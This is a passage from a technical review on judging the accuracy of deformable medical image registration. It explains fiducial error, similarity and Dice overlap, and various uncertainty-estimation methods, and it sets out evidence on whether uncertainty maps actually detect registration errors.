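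A very large FRE, however, can reveal a blunder. In the example with four fiducials, ordinary noise would push the FRE above 2.7 mm only about once in a thousand registrations. A reading of 6 mm almost certainly means that a marker has moved, or that someone touched the wrong point or paired the points in the wrong order. This is consistent with Fitzpatrick's proof, which assumes a fixed level of noise that does not include blunders. The team should stop and repeat the registration after such a reading, but a low reading does not rule out a blunder that moved all the points together.

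### Image similarity

A learned deformable model usually has no fiducials and so no FRE. Users instead judge its fit mainly by how closely the warped scan resembles the fixed one and how well organ outlines overlap. Fitzpatrick's proof does not cover these measures, and they carry some information about the true error. But both can be good when the mapping is wrong.

Rohlfing and Avants (2012), in *"Nonparametric Local Smoothing" is not image registration*, showed this for image similarity with a program named CURT, the "Completely Useless Registration Tool". CURT sorts the pixels of each image from darkest to brightest and pairs them by rank, so the darkest pixel in one image is matched with the darkest in the other. The warped image then looks the same as the fixed image, although the mapping has nothing to do with what the images show.

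Rohlfing and Avants were criticising a published method whose developers had judged it by similarity. CURT scored higher than that method on every image pair and every similarity measure. On a picture of a ball, for example, CURT's result had a correlation of 0.962 with the fixed image, compared with 0.745 for the published method.

The smoothness penalty in medical programs rules out a mapping like CURT's, which scatters neighbouring pixels across the image. But many smooth mappings still make the images look alike, especially in uniform tissue.

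A second problem is that the program has often just optimised similarity. The radiotherapy paper *Tools and recommendations for commissioning and quality assurance of deformable image registration* warns that scoring a registration with a measure from its own cost function gives biased results. The same applies to scoring a network on its training loss.

### Organ overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Dice coefficient. If A is the organ's outlined volume in the fixed image and B is the volume that the registration carries over from the moving image, then

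Dice = 2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Overlap has an advantage over image similarity if the model never saw the outlines in training, because the model cannot have optimised overlap directly. *Unsupervised learning of spatially varying regularization for diffeomorphic image registration* (2024), which kept its outlines out of training, calls Dice an "indirect but adequate metric" of accuracy.

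How well the Dice coefficient reveals a shift depends on the size of the structure. If a box slides sideways by a distance s, its Dice coefficient with its old position is 1 − s/w, where w is its width. A shift of 7 mm leaves a 100 mm box with a Dice of 0.93 and a 10 mm box with 0.3. Real anatomy behaves similarly. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) cites a study in which a shift of about 7 mm gave a Dice of 0.92 for the whole liver but 0.65 for blood vessels and other thin structures. Despite the liver's high score, 7 mm is more than the 3 to 5 mm margin in the prostate treatment described earlier.

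The same review reports Torsten Rohlfing's finding that the overlap of small, localised structures could distinguish accurate deformable registrations from inaccurate ones, but the overlap of large structures could not. Shape also matters, because a long bone can rotate about its own length with almost no change in overlap. Even a perfect match of the liver's outline does not show whether the registration has put a tumour inside it in the right place.

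Overlap is still some evidence of accurate alignment. In *OncoReg* (2025), a competition for registration methods in cancer treatment, Dice and TRE had a rank correlation of −0.52, so better overlap tended to go with smaller error at landmarks. But that correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings, and some methods with similar Dice scores had noticeably different TREs.

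### A test with known deformations

Barbieri, La Barbera and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Intra-Patient 3D Deformable Multimodal Image Registration*, tested learned models on scans whose correct alignment was known. They took aligned pairs of brain scans, each pair showing the same person in two types of MRI. They then applied a random smooth deformation to one scan of each pair, moving its control points by up to 15 voxels (15 to 19 mm) in each direction, and ran seven registration programs on the result.

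Their "field error" is the difference between the displacement a program recovers and the true displacement, as a percentage of the true displacement. A program that reported zero displacement everywhere would score 100%. The table gives average results for some of the programs on 141 healthy adults.

| Program | Overlap (Dice, %) | Image dissimilarity | Field error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 116.2 | 100 |
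| VoxelMorph (learned) | 54.7 | 8.7 | 142 |
| GradICON (learned) | 57.0 | 17.7 | 211 |
| M2M-GradICON (learned) | 45.0 | 91.8 | 94 |
| ANTs SyN, given only outlines (classical) | 86.3 | 139.1 | 98.5 |

VoxelMorph made the images match most closely, but its displacements were further from the truth than no displacement. M2M-GradICON came closest to the true deformation, but would have looked like the worst of these three learned models to anyone who checked only overlap and similarity. All three were trained to minimise the dissimilarity measure in the table, which partly explains the low dissimilarity scores of VoxelMorph and GradICON.

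The field errors probably make the anatomical mistakes look worse than they were. Barbieri and colleagues caution against treating field error as a direct measure of accuracy, because different deformations can produce the same image. The skull barely shows in one of the two scan types, so a program could distort it badly with little effect on the alignment of the brain. The learned models also ran on default settings, while the researchers tuned the classical programs for each dataset. The test is better evidence that a good score does not determine the mapping than it is of how far any of these models would mislead a surgeon.

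Overlap can mislead when outlines drive the registration, as the classical program in the last row shows. On a second dataset, of patients with brain tumours, it reached a Dice of 93% and matched the outlines to about 1 mm, with almost no folding of tissue, but its field error was 99.7%. The program had received only the outlines, so only smoothness determined where the rest of the tissue went. Outlines also guide the deformable registration in Ethos, so a close match at the bladder and rectum would not by itself confirm the position of a target between them.

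The artificial deformations may also have been easier than real ones. On real pelvic scans of 16 children, where the true deformation was unknown, the best program that worked without outlines raised the average Dice from 67.0% before registration to 67.1%.

None of these scores can replace a check at landmarks that the registration did not use, and a model's own estimate of its uncertainty is different from both. However, some similarity measures give a value at every voxel, and the resulting maps can guide visual inspection by showing areas of low similarity that need a closer look. For radiotherapy, *Tools and recommendations for commissioning and quality assurance of deformable image registration* advises using at least one such map when the registration carries quantitative information, such as dose, from one scan to another. There is no general threshold for an acceptable value, because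 similarity values depend heavily on the images and scan types.

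## What a registration uncertainty estimate measures

An uncertainty map shows how far the mapped position of each point could move and still be plausible, whereas a similarity map shows where two images still look different after registration. The uncertainty at a point in the liver is small if ten plausible mappings all send it to within 1 mm of the same place, and large if they scatter it over 15 mm. Each value on the uncertainty map is usually the variance of those positions or its square root, the standard deviation in millimetres.

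Methods differ in which mappings they treat as plausible. None has access to the true mapping, so the spread of plausible mappings describes the images and the model. Researchers have to test whether the spread also increases with the registration error, using scans where they know the true mapping.

### Where the spread comes from

Part of the spread comes from the images. Noise and artifacts hide the anatomy, and in a uniform stretch of liver many mappings align the two scans equally well. *A survey on deep learning in medical image registration* (2023) calls this aleatoric uncertainty, and better images may reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, for example from too little training data or an unsuitable network design, and more data can reduce it.

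The uncertainty estimate also depends on the smoothness penalty. At a single point in a uniform region, the images contain no information about the displacement u. If the penalty is ½λu² and the program treats it as a negative log probability, u is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√λ. The uncertainty is 5 mm when λ is 0.04 per square millimetre and 1 mm when λ is 1, although the images are the same. If the tissue moved 10 mm, the program with λ at 1 would still estimate a displacement of zero, plus or minus 1 mm.

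Penalties used in practice compare neighbouring points, so a uniform region takes its displacement partly from the nearest visible edges, but the penalty's strength, λ, still affects the spread. Grzech, Azampour and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in non-rigid image registration*, note that both the mapping and its uncertainty are highly sensitive to this strength. An engineer can therefore lower the uncertainty shown on the map by making the model stiffer, without learning anything new about the patient.

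### Probabilistic registration

Probabilistic registration turns the loss described earlier, D + λS, into a probability for every possible mapping φ:

p(φ | F, M) ∝ exp(−D(M∘φ, F)) × exp(−λ · S(φ))

A mapping with a low loss gets a high probability. This probability is proportional to a likelihood, which favours mappings that make the images match, times a prior, which favours smooth ones. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a 2013 method by Risholm and colleagues that works this way.

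No program can list the probability of every mapping, because each mapping consists of millions of numbers. Grzech and colleagues draw samples instead:

1. Start from a guess at the mapping.
2. Adjust it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Add a small random disturbance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and discard the early results, which still depend on the guess.
5. Keep mappings from widely spaced steps and compute their standard deviation at each point.

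Without step 3, this would be an ordinary search that stops at the best fit. The disturbance keeps the mapping moving, and over a long run it spends more time near probable mappings than near improbable ones. For a pair of brain scans, the researchers ran two chains for a million steps each and kept 500 samples in total. At about 25 steps a second on their computer, a million steps would take about 11 hours.

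A faster alternative, variational inference, assumes the distribution is normal and searches for the mean and spread that fit best. It took about three minutes per pair. Neither approach needs training, but both compute their own registration, so a clinic cannot use them to check a mapping that another program has produced.

The uncertainty estimate also depends on how much weight the images get. Neighbouring voxels carry overlapping information, so a program that counts each voxel as separate evidence will report too little uncertainty. Grzech and colleagues reduce the weight of the image term to allow for this.

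### A network that outputs a variance

A network can learn to output a variance along with the mapping. If engineers have true mappings to train on, they can use this loss at each point:

(φ − φ*)² / σ² + log σ²

Here φ* is the true displacement, φ is the network's displacement and σ² is the variance it outputs. Increasing σ² shrinks the first term but raises the second, and the total is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The network therefore learns how large its errors tend to be on images like those in the training set. But most registration networks are trained without true displacements.

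*Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Diffeomorphic Registration for Images and Surfaces* (Dalca, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to train a registration network without known correct mappings. The network outputs a mean and a variance at each point. These describe a velocity, which the software converts into a mapping that does not fold. At each training step, the software draws a random mapping from this distribution, warps the moving image with it and compares the result with the fixed image. Near a sharp edge, a wide spread produces poor matches, so the network learns to output a small variance there. In a uniform region, a wide spread hardly affects the match.

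The prior limits the variance in a uniform region. For a point with variance v, the loss contains the term ½(6λv − log v), where 6 is the number of neighbours each point has in a three-dimensional grid. This term is smallest when v = 1/(6λ). So where the images contain no information, a perfectly trained network would output a variance that depends only on the λ the engineers chose.

The network computes the variance and the mapping in the same pass, in under a second, but an existing network needs retraining to produce the variance. Dalca and colleagues left analysis of the uncertainty to later work.

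Grzech and colleagues then trained a network of this kind, a version of VoxelMorph, and compared it with their sampler and with variational inference. On one pair of brain scans, all three were about equally accurate, with a Dice score of 0.79 or 0.80 for medium-sized structures. But variational inference gave higher uncertainty values than sampling, and VoxelMorph gave much lower values than either. Using a coarser grid of control points to describe the mapping also changed the uncertainty, while accuracy stayed comparable. A clinic therefore cannot take an alarm threshold of, say, 2 mm from one method and apply it to another.

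### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same pair of images N times. Each pass uses a different set of units and gives a slightly different mapping φᵢ. The uncertainty at a point is the variance around the mean mapping φ̄:

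u² = (1/N) Σ |φᵢ − φ̄|²

*TransMorph* (2021) builds the necessary dropout layers into a registration network. A network without them needs redesigning and retraining. *From Registration Uncertainty to Segmentation Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the variance across passes covers only the model's part of the uncertainty. In uniform tissue, for example, all the passes might give the same smooth mapping even though many other mappings would fit the images equally well.

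An ensemble applies the same variance formula to several separate models. Engineers can train each one on a different selection of scans, which multiplies the computation needed for training. Snapshot sampling needs less computation because engineers train only one network. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. The network settles into a different solution after each cycle, and they save a copy of the network each time.

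The members of an ensemble need not be registration networks. In *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Dose Accumulation in Adaptive Radiotherapy*, Hémon, Lebret and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran a classical search on scans of nine patients with cervical cancer, comparing the images through a different set of features each time. Most of the feature sets came from versions of TotalSegmentator, a network that outlines organs and bones, and the others came from a general image network and a hand-designed descriptor. They used disagreement between the runs as their measure of uncertainty. Some of that disagreement may reflect their choice of feature sets, though, since features tuned to vertebrae may contain little information about the bladder.

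Another version of the method added random noise to the scaling factors inside TotalSegmentator and retrained only those factors and the matching offsets on 20 patients. Each random draw gave a different set of features, which was used to compute a separate registration.

Uncertainty maps can differ even within one framework. *Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms* (2026) refines a heart registration in several steps and estimates uncertainty in two ways. The map that the network predicts directly is smooth, with the highest values around the heart muscle and tissue boundaries. The other map, computed from how much the registration changes between steps, has finer detail and follows the boundaries less closely.

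### Warping the input of a finished model

Hospitals often receive a network as a finished product that outputs one mapping and no variance. Tian and colleagues' method only requires running such a network repeatedly. It relies on a property called transformation equivariance. If someone slides the source image (the moving image) by 3 mm before registration, the anatomy has not changed, so the network's output should change by exactly enough to compensate. For a source image A, a target image B, a network f and a warp τ, this means

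f(A, B) = τ ∘ f(A∘τ, B)

The algorithm measures how far the network departs from this rule:

1. Draw a small random warp τₙ.
2. Apply it to the source image.
3. Register the warped source to the target with the unchanged network.
4. Combine the network's mapping with τₙ, which undoes the warp and gives a mapping gₙ between the original images.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 N times.
6. At each point y of the target, compute the mean position μ(y) and the uncertainty

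u(y) = √[ (1/N) Σ |gₙ(y) − μ(y)|² ]

Tian and colleagues used 50 warps of one type at a time. They shifted the image by up to 1% of its size, sheared it by a factor of up to 0.02, scaled it by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1, or bent it locally by moving control points, spaced 10 pixels apart, by up to 12.5 pixels. These choices affect the result, since a network's output may stay the same under slight shifts but change under local bending.

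With uniGradICON, a network trained on many parts of the body, one registration took 0.2 seconds. Computing the uncertainty map took about 12 seconds with shifts, shears or scaling and 28 seconds with local bending, and needed at most 15% more graphics memory. Either time would fit easily into an online adaptive session. The researchers have not tested the method on classical search programs, which several of the clinical products described earlier still use for registration.

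| Method | What changes from one mapping to the next | Does an existing network need retraining? | Time or computing per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Grzech and colleagues) | Random disturbances in the search | No, but the method replaces it | Hours |
| Variational inference (Grzech and colleagues) | Random draws from a fitted normal distribution | No, but the method replaces it | About 3 minutes |
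| Variance output (Dalca and colleagues) | Nothing, as the network predicts the spread | Yes | Under a second |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | Yes, unless it has dropout layers | One pass per sample |
| Ensemble | The network, or the features it supplies | Usually, several times | One registration per member |
| Input warps (Tian and colleagues) | The source image | No | 12 to 28 seconds for 50 warps |

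### Intrinsic spread and bias jitter

Tian and colleagues also worked out what their variance contains. Let φ(y) be the true position of a point y. When the network registers an image warped by τ, its output differs from the correct answer by an error ε, with mean m(τ) and covariance Σ(τ). The covariance is a measure of how much the error would vary between repeated registrations of the same warped pair, as it would with dropout on.

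Undoing the warp also stretches or turns the error. The matrix J, the local slope of τ, describes this effect. For small errors, the combined mapping is g(y) = φ(y) + Jε, and its covariance is

Cov[g] = E[J Σ(τ) Jᵀ] + Cov[J m(τ)]

where E is the average over all warps.

The first term is the intrinsic spread, the average scatter of the network's outputs for a given warp. The second is the bias jitter, the amount the mean error varies from one warp to another. A deterministic network always produces the same output for the same images, so its intrinsic spread is zero and the uncertainty map consists entirely of bias jitter.

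The expected squared error of a single registration also has two parts:

mean squared error = |m|² + trace of Σ

The trace adds up the variances in the three directions. Scatter contributes to both the error and the uncertainty, but the size of the mean error m affects only the error.

### Why a constant error has no variance

For shifts, J leaves the error unchanged, and the formula becomes

Var[g] = E[Σ(t)] + Var[m(t)]

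where t is the shift. Suppose a deterministic network makes the same error b after every shift. Then Σ(t) is zero, m(t) is always b, and the variance of a constant is zero. The uncertainty is therefore zero however large b is.

Imagine a network that always matches a vertebra to its neighbour, about 30 mm away. A point that belongs at 100 mm along the spine in the source scan ends up at 130 mm:

| Shift of the source scan | Correct position in the shifted scan | Network's position | Position after undoing the shift |
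|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 100 mm | 130 mm | 130 mm |
| 3 mm | 97 mm | 127 mm | 130 mm |
| −4 mm | 104 mm | 134 mm | 130 mm |

All fifty shifts would give 130 mm, so the map would show full confidence at a point where the target registration error is 30 mm.

Other warps would not help if the network kept matching the point to the same wrong vertebra, because undoing each warp would return the point to the same wrong place. For example, enlarging the source scan by 10% also puts the neighbouring vertebra 10% further away, but undoing the enlargement brings the error back to 30 mm. The same happens with local bending, which moves the wrong vertebra too. The network would therefore pass the equivariance test despite the error.

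The method would detect the error if some of the warps changed the match. If one of the 50 runs found the correct vertebra, the standard deviation would be about 4 mm, and if half did, it would be 15 mm. But a 1% shift is only 4 mm on a scan 400 mm long, which is small compared with the spacing of the vertebrae. It would probably change the match only in patients where the network was already close to matching the other vertebra.

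Tian and colleagues note that a network can be "more wrong than uncertain". They suspect this of SynthMorph, a brain registration network that was not designed for large overall shifts. Conversely, a network's answers can vary widely around the correct position. Tian and colleagues argue that high uncertainty is still a useful warning then, even if one particular registration happens to be accurate.

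The variance from dropout or an ensemble measures how far predictions spread around their own mean. If every dropout pass or ensemble member aligns to the same wrong vertebra, that shared error does not add to the variance. Ensemble members trained on the same scans may well share such an error. *Adaptive Conditional Contrast-Agnostic Deformable Image Registration with Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) makes a similar criticism of probabilistic registration, whose variance may not correlate with the error.

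In principle, probabilistic registration could do better here, because both vertebrae match the image well. The distribution should therefore have a peak at each, and a complete set of samples would include both. But variational inference with a normal distribution can fit only one peak, and Grzech and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler moves slowly between peaks. When they started it from different mappings on brain scans, the uncertainty changed by at most about 0.2 mm. This is reassuring for brain scans, but it may not hold for the spine, where nearly identical vertebrae lie 30 mm apart.

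### Uncertainty about position and about tissue

A surgeon removing a tumour needs to know whether the tissue at a given point is tumour, which may be clear even when the point's exact mapping is not. *On the Ambiguity of Registration Uncertainty* (Luo, Frisken and colleagues, 2018) therefore distinguishes transformation uncertainty, which is about where a point maps to, from label uncertainty, which is about what is there.

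The uncertainty of a point's displacement and of its tissue label can both be measured with entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In a hypothetical example, a point has nine possible displacements with similar probabilities. The entropy of the displacement is 3.15, close to the maximum of 3.17, so a conventional uncertainty map would show the point as highly uncertain. But eight of the nine displacements map the point to tumour, so the entropy of the tissue label is only 0.4, equivalent to a probability of about 92% that the point is tumour. A surgeon who relied on the uncertainty map would distrust a label that was fairly certain.

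The reverse occurred in a registration of two real brain MRI scans. Of two points that could each be either white matter or a ventricle (a fluid-filled space), the one with the more certain mapping had the less certain label. This can happen near a boundary, where a shift of 1 mm may be enough to change the tissue. A map of transformation uncertainty could therefore look reassuring at the edge of a tumour, where the surgeon has to decide what to cut.

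The task determines which kind of uncertainty matters. A needle biopsy of one particular spot inside a large tumour requires an accurate position, not just confirmation that the needle is somewhere in the tumour. Label uncertainty also doesn't reveal constant errors. If every sampled mapping leads to the same wrong vertebra, the estimate shows no uncertainty about the label even though it is wrong.

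Luo and colleagues also found that the most probable mapping does not always lead to the most probable label. Several less likely displacements can all point to the same tissue and together outweigh the most likely one. They tested both ways of choosing a label by registering a brain scan to an artificially deformed copy of itself, using image brightness as the label. The label with the highest combined probability was closer to the truth than the one from the most likely mapping at some points, and further from it at others.

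Some maps measure uncertainty in brightness alone. The deep learning survey calls this appearance uncertainty and recommends computing it as the mean squared difference between the sampled warped images and the fixed image. That difference measures image similarity, so a meaningless mapping can score well on it, as CURT's did.

A more useful approach is to carry the spread of mappings through to the quantity that the clinician will use. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical uncertainty estimation for learning-based registration in neuroimaging*, pass uncertainty at individual points on to the overall transformation and then to later analyses of the brain. For radiation dose, Hémon and colleagues use each mapping in the ensemble to transfer a session's dose to the planning CT, then compute the standard deviation at each point. For a prescribed 45 Gy, the average uncertainty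 was 0.27 Gy in the main target and 1.09 Gy in the bladder. Part of the difference probably comes from how steeply the dose varies. The dose is usually nearly uniform inside a target, so a mapping can be several millimetres out there with little effect on the total. The same error matters much more where the dose falls steeply.

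## Whether uncertainty estimates find the actual errors

An uncertainty map works as a check only if its values are related to the real error. They could be related in three ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another:

- **Ranking:** points with higher uncertainty tend to have larger errors.
- **Calibration:** the stated size is right, so errors are typically about 2 mm where the map gives a standard deviation of 2 mm.
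- **Detection:** an alarm set at some level of uncertainty catches most dangerous errors without going off too often.

Suppose three points have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 mm and errors of 1, 4 and 30 mm. The uncertainties rank the errors perfectly but are badly calibrated, because they are far too small. A map that gives 5 mm everywhere may be calibrated on average, but it doesn't show which points have larger errors.

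To test ranking, researchers only need points where they know which errors are larger. To test calibration, they need errors in the same unit as the uncertainty, over many registrations. To test detection, they have to decide how large an error is dangerous, collect enough errors of that size, and run the alarm on ordinary cases to count false alarms. Dangerous errors are hard to collect, which may be why most studies test ranking. Luximon and colleagues found only seven in the records of two radiotherapy centres.

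A study can rank points within one scan to show where a registration is least trustworthy, or rank whole registrations to show which patients to worry about. An off-by-one vertebra error shifts the whole image, so ranking points within it would not reveal the error.

### Landmarks in brain surgery

Brain tissue moves during tumour surgery, so a surgeon who sees a mismatch between two registered scans may not know whether the registration failed or the tissue changed. An uncertainty map could help if low uncertainty reliably meant low error. Many clinicians assumed it did, but apparently nobody had checked until *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?* (Luo, Frisken and colleagues, 2019) compared uncertainty with error on 23 sets of ultrasound scans from patients with brain tumours.

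Their software matched distinctive features between an earlier and a later scan. It then used a Gaussian process, a statistical method of interpolation, to estimate the displacement and its uncertainty everywhere else. The researchers measured the error at landmarks that the interpolation had not used, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error. This is 1 if ranking the landmarks by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

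The average rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.29 for landmarks that people marked and 0.40 for landmarks that software detected, so uncertainty accounted for roughly 8% and 16% of the variation in the errors' ranking. Luo and colleagues also averaged the uncertainty over small cubes around the landmarks and compared it with the mismatch in brightness. Those correlations were consistently low. They concluded that using this uncertainty in practice may not be feasible.

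The formula for the uncertainty suggests why the relation was weak. At any point,

variance = 1 − cᵀK⁻¹c

Here K holds the assumed correlations between the displacements of the matched features, and c holds those between the point and each feature. With a single feature at distance r, the variance is 1 − exp(−2r²/a), where a sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The formula uses distances but not measured displacements, so the map does not change if the software matches a feature to the wrong place. A landmark far from every matched feature also gets a high uncertainty even if the tissue there hardly moved. Luo and colleagues suspect that this lowered the correlation for the hand-marked landmarks.

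This was a pilot study of one classical method, so it does not settle the question for neural networks.

### Pretrained networks and known deformations

Tian and colleagues experimented with three pretrained networks and four parts of the body, but they report how uncertainty compares with error only for uniGradICON on brain, abdominal and heart scans, and for SynthMorph on brain scans. For the third network, TransMorph, they compared their uncertainty maps with dropout maps. The two agreed closely, but both could be wrong. For the lung, they examined a few individual cases.

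The researchers deformed a scan in a known way, which gave them the true mapping, and had the network register the original to the deformed copy. Some deformations were random, and others came from registering two real scans with a classical program. In both cases the two images show the same tissue, so nothing has appeared, disappeared or changed contrast, making the task easier than real registration.

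uniGradICON's uncertainty correlated positively with its error in every setting. The correlation was strong when the known deformation was a shift or another linear change, and moderate when it bent the tissue. It was lower for the heart than for the brain or abdomen. SynthMorph's uncertainty correlated strongly with its error for bending, but much less for shifts and other linear changes.

In one brain scan registered by uniGradICON, the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.71 to 0.78 in three of the four settings, while the rank correlation was only about 0.5. Pearson correlation gives more weight to extreme values, so the largest errors probably coincided with very high uncertainty, while uncertainty matched the ranking of the smaller errors less closely. This is encouraging because the largest errors matter most. On a scale where 0 means the errors are ordered perfectly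 and 1 means they are ordered randomly, the uncertainty maps scored between 0.29 and 0.47.

The SynthMorph result is less encouraging, because the network's error was probably larger than its estimated uncertainty. Tian and colleagues consider this acceptable because people do not normally use the network for large linear movements. But a clinic most needs a run-time check when a patient falls outside the range the model handles well, and staff may not know that this has happened.

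The maps did respond to missing anatomy. When Tian and colleagues registered chest CBCTs to CTs, uncertainty rose where the CBCT's field of view ended. They also examined brain scans from before and after tumour surgery in five more patients. The maps highlighted the tumour region in four and showed nothing prominent in the fifth, whose two scans looked very similar.

### Comparing whole registrations

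In *Structured SIR*, Simpson and Campbell (2026) tested both kinds of ranking. They registered the brain scans of 50 people to one another, which gave 2,450 ordered pairs. They measured accuracy by the Dice overlap of brain structures and uncertainty by the entropy of the tissue labels.

In the paper's method, a network produces a distribution of mappings. The software draws 1,200 mappings from it, weights each by how well it fits the images and how smooth it is, and picks 80 according to those weights. This takes less than five seconds. The table compares the best version of this method with two older approaches. The ordering error measures how badly the uncertainty ranks points near the edges of structures, with 0 being perfect.

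| Method | Ordering error within a scan | Correlation of uncertainty with Dice across pairs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference (four versions) | 0.082 to 0.085 | +0.03 to +0.09 | 0.126 to 0.129 |
| Ensemble of five VoxelMorph networks | 0.101 | −0.41 | 0.122 |
| Structured SIR, best version | 0.064 | −0.42 | 0.103 |

All of these models were about equally accurate, with an average Dice of about 0.80. A useful uncertainty estimate should have a strongly negative correlation with Dice. For the variational models the correlation was slightly positive, so their uncertainty tended to be a little higher for the pairs they registered better. The VoxelMorph ensemble ranked whole registrations almost as well as Structured SIR, but was the worst of the three at ranking points within a scan. A hospital deciding which patients to recheck might therefore choose a different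 method from one deciding where in the scan to look.

Structured SIR can also represent several distinct solutions. For one pair of brains, its samples fell into two groups that placed the edge of a ventricle differently, with Dice scores of 0.864 and 0.862. Nobody has shown that it would find both candidate matches when the error is a shift of one vertebra. It samples its 1,200 mappings from a normal distribution around the network's prediction, so a match 30 mm away would appear only if that distribution were wide enough.

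### The most uncertain fifth of the image

In September 2026, *Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms* reported how much the 20% of pixels with the highest uncertainty in each heart image overlapped with the 20% with the largest error. The median overlap was 51.1% on MRI scans and 60.7% on ultrasound, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

On MRI, 49% of the worst pixels lay outside the area that the map marked as most uncertain, as did 39% on ultrasound. Used as an alarm for individual pixels, the map would have a sensitivity of 51% on MRI and 61% on ultrasound, and would also flag about 12% and 10%, respectively, of the pixels that were not among the worst. A clinician who trusts the map will look away from the errors it misses, so those errors are more likely to go unnoticed than they would be with no map.

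Some of the misses were off by only a few pixels. Allowing an offset of one pixel raised the overlap to 69.1% and 76.0%, and allowing three pixels raised it to 79.7% and 88.5%. But allowing an offset enlarges the areas, so the overlap expected by chance also rises, to above 20%.

The "error" in this test was the difference in brightness between the warped and fixed images, so misalignment inside uniform tissue would not count. *Adaptive Conditional Contrast-Agnostic Deformable Image Registration with Uncertainty Estimation* reports that when pixels were removed from a heart scan, starting with the most uncertain, the average error of the rest fell steadily. It also measured error as a mismatch between images, so it has the same limitation. Results can be worse when error is measured on anatomy. According to *From Registration Uncertainty to Segmentation Uncertainty*, neither uncertainty about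 the mapping nor uncertainty about the warped image's appearance was an effective guide to errors in outlines carried from one scan to another.

Some fifth of every image also ranks as the most uncertain, even when the registration is excellent, so an overlap test cannot show when a team should stop and investigate.

### Whether the stated size is right

The recursive heart study also provides a test of calibration. It used the registration to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The researchers then disturbed the mapping 50 times, by amounts based on the uncertainty map, to get a 95% interval for each patient. On the MRI scans the average interval was about 2.6 percentage points, while the average error was 14.9 points, so most of the true values must have been far outside their intervals.

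One cause was that the network tended to underestimate how far the heart wall moved, which made the ejection fraction too low. Random disturbances around a biased mapping do not reveal this kind of bias. Another cause was probably that the researchers rescaled the uncertainty values to a common range before training on them, which preserved their order but discarded their size in pixels. The same map can therefore rank errors much better than chance and still give a doctor a badly misleading interval.

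Simpson and Campbell's calibration errors apply to tissue labels. An error of 0.103 means a label's stated probability differed from how often the label was correct by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 13 for variational inference.

### From a ranking to an alarm

*Registration uncertainty in deforming organs* (Heiselman, Jarnagin and Miga, 2022) came closer to testing error detection. In soft-tissue surgery, the software often has only sparse measurements of the organ and has to infer how the rest has deformed. The study tested whether two uncertainty measures could identify regions with a large target registration error (TRE) in more than 6,000 registrations. Both measures are based on how the influence of the sparse measurements decreases with distance.

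The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad region has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The reported AUC was above 0.87 for finding regions where the deformable registration was less accurate than rigid registration was on average, and about 0.8 for finding errors above 10 mm.

An AUC does not give the number of false alarms, which depends on the threshold. If the uncertainty values of good and bad regions follow two normal curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.8, a threshold that catches 90% of the bad regions also flags about 54% of the good ones. With an AUC of 0.87, it flags about 38%. A surgeon would probably soon ignore such an alarm, and the problem gets worse when bad cases are rare.

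### Predicting the error directly

Engineers can train a second network to estimate how far two registered images are out of alignment, instead of measuring how much the first model's answers vary. This could catch an error that is the same in every answer, because the estimate is based on the alignment itself. But the second network needs training examples with known errors.

Salari, Rasoulian and colleagues (2023), in *FocalErrorNet*, built such a network for brain surgery, where surgeons register an MRI to ultrasound:

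1. They took scans of 22 patients from before tumour removal and aligned them using landmarks.
2. They deformed each ultrasound scan ten times at random, moving control points by up to 30 mm.
3. They cut matching cubes, about 16 mm across, from the MRI and the ultrasound around the landmarks.
4. They trained the network to estimate the average displacement in each cube.

On patients outside its training data, the network's error estimates were off by 0.59 mm on average and had a correlation of 0.82 with the true error. An older network trained on the same data was off by 1.69 mm, with a correlation of 0.61. The test set was a fifth of the patients, so only four or five people.

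When Salari and colleagues moved the cubes up to 10 voxels (5 mm) away from the landmarks, the average mistake rose to 1.28 mm and the correlation fell to 0.41. They attribute this to cubes that contained few visible features or extended beyond the ultrasound's field of view. People choose landmarks because they are easy to recognise, so the figures away from them are probably a better guide to an arbitrary spot near a tumour. The network also estimated its own uncertainty from 200 dropout passes, and this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.70 with its mistakes.

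The random deformations limit what the network can have learned, because they usually misalign tissue in ways that look wrong up close. A spine matched one vertebra too low still looks right at that scale, and a network that sees only a 16 mm cube could not count vertebrae, regardless of its training.

*Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* describes related work in radiotherapy by Smolders and colleagues, whose networks predict the uncertainty of a deformable registration for use in dose calculations. The results were promising in the head and neck and the lung. The recursive heart study also trained a second network, but to predict the spread of the registration network's answers rather than their error. This avoids the need for known errors, but it again misses constant errors, which don't affect the spread.

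### Uncertainty in the accumulated dose

A radiotherapy team may want to know how much dose each part of the bladder has received over a course of treatment. The bladder changes shape between sessions, so software has to use deformable registration to map each day's dose onto the planning CT before adding the doses together. A registration error assigns dose to the wrong tissue.

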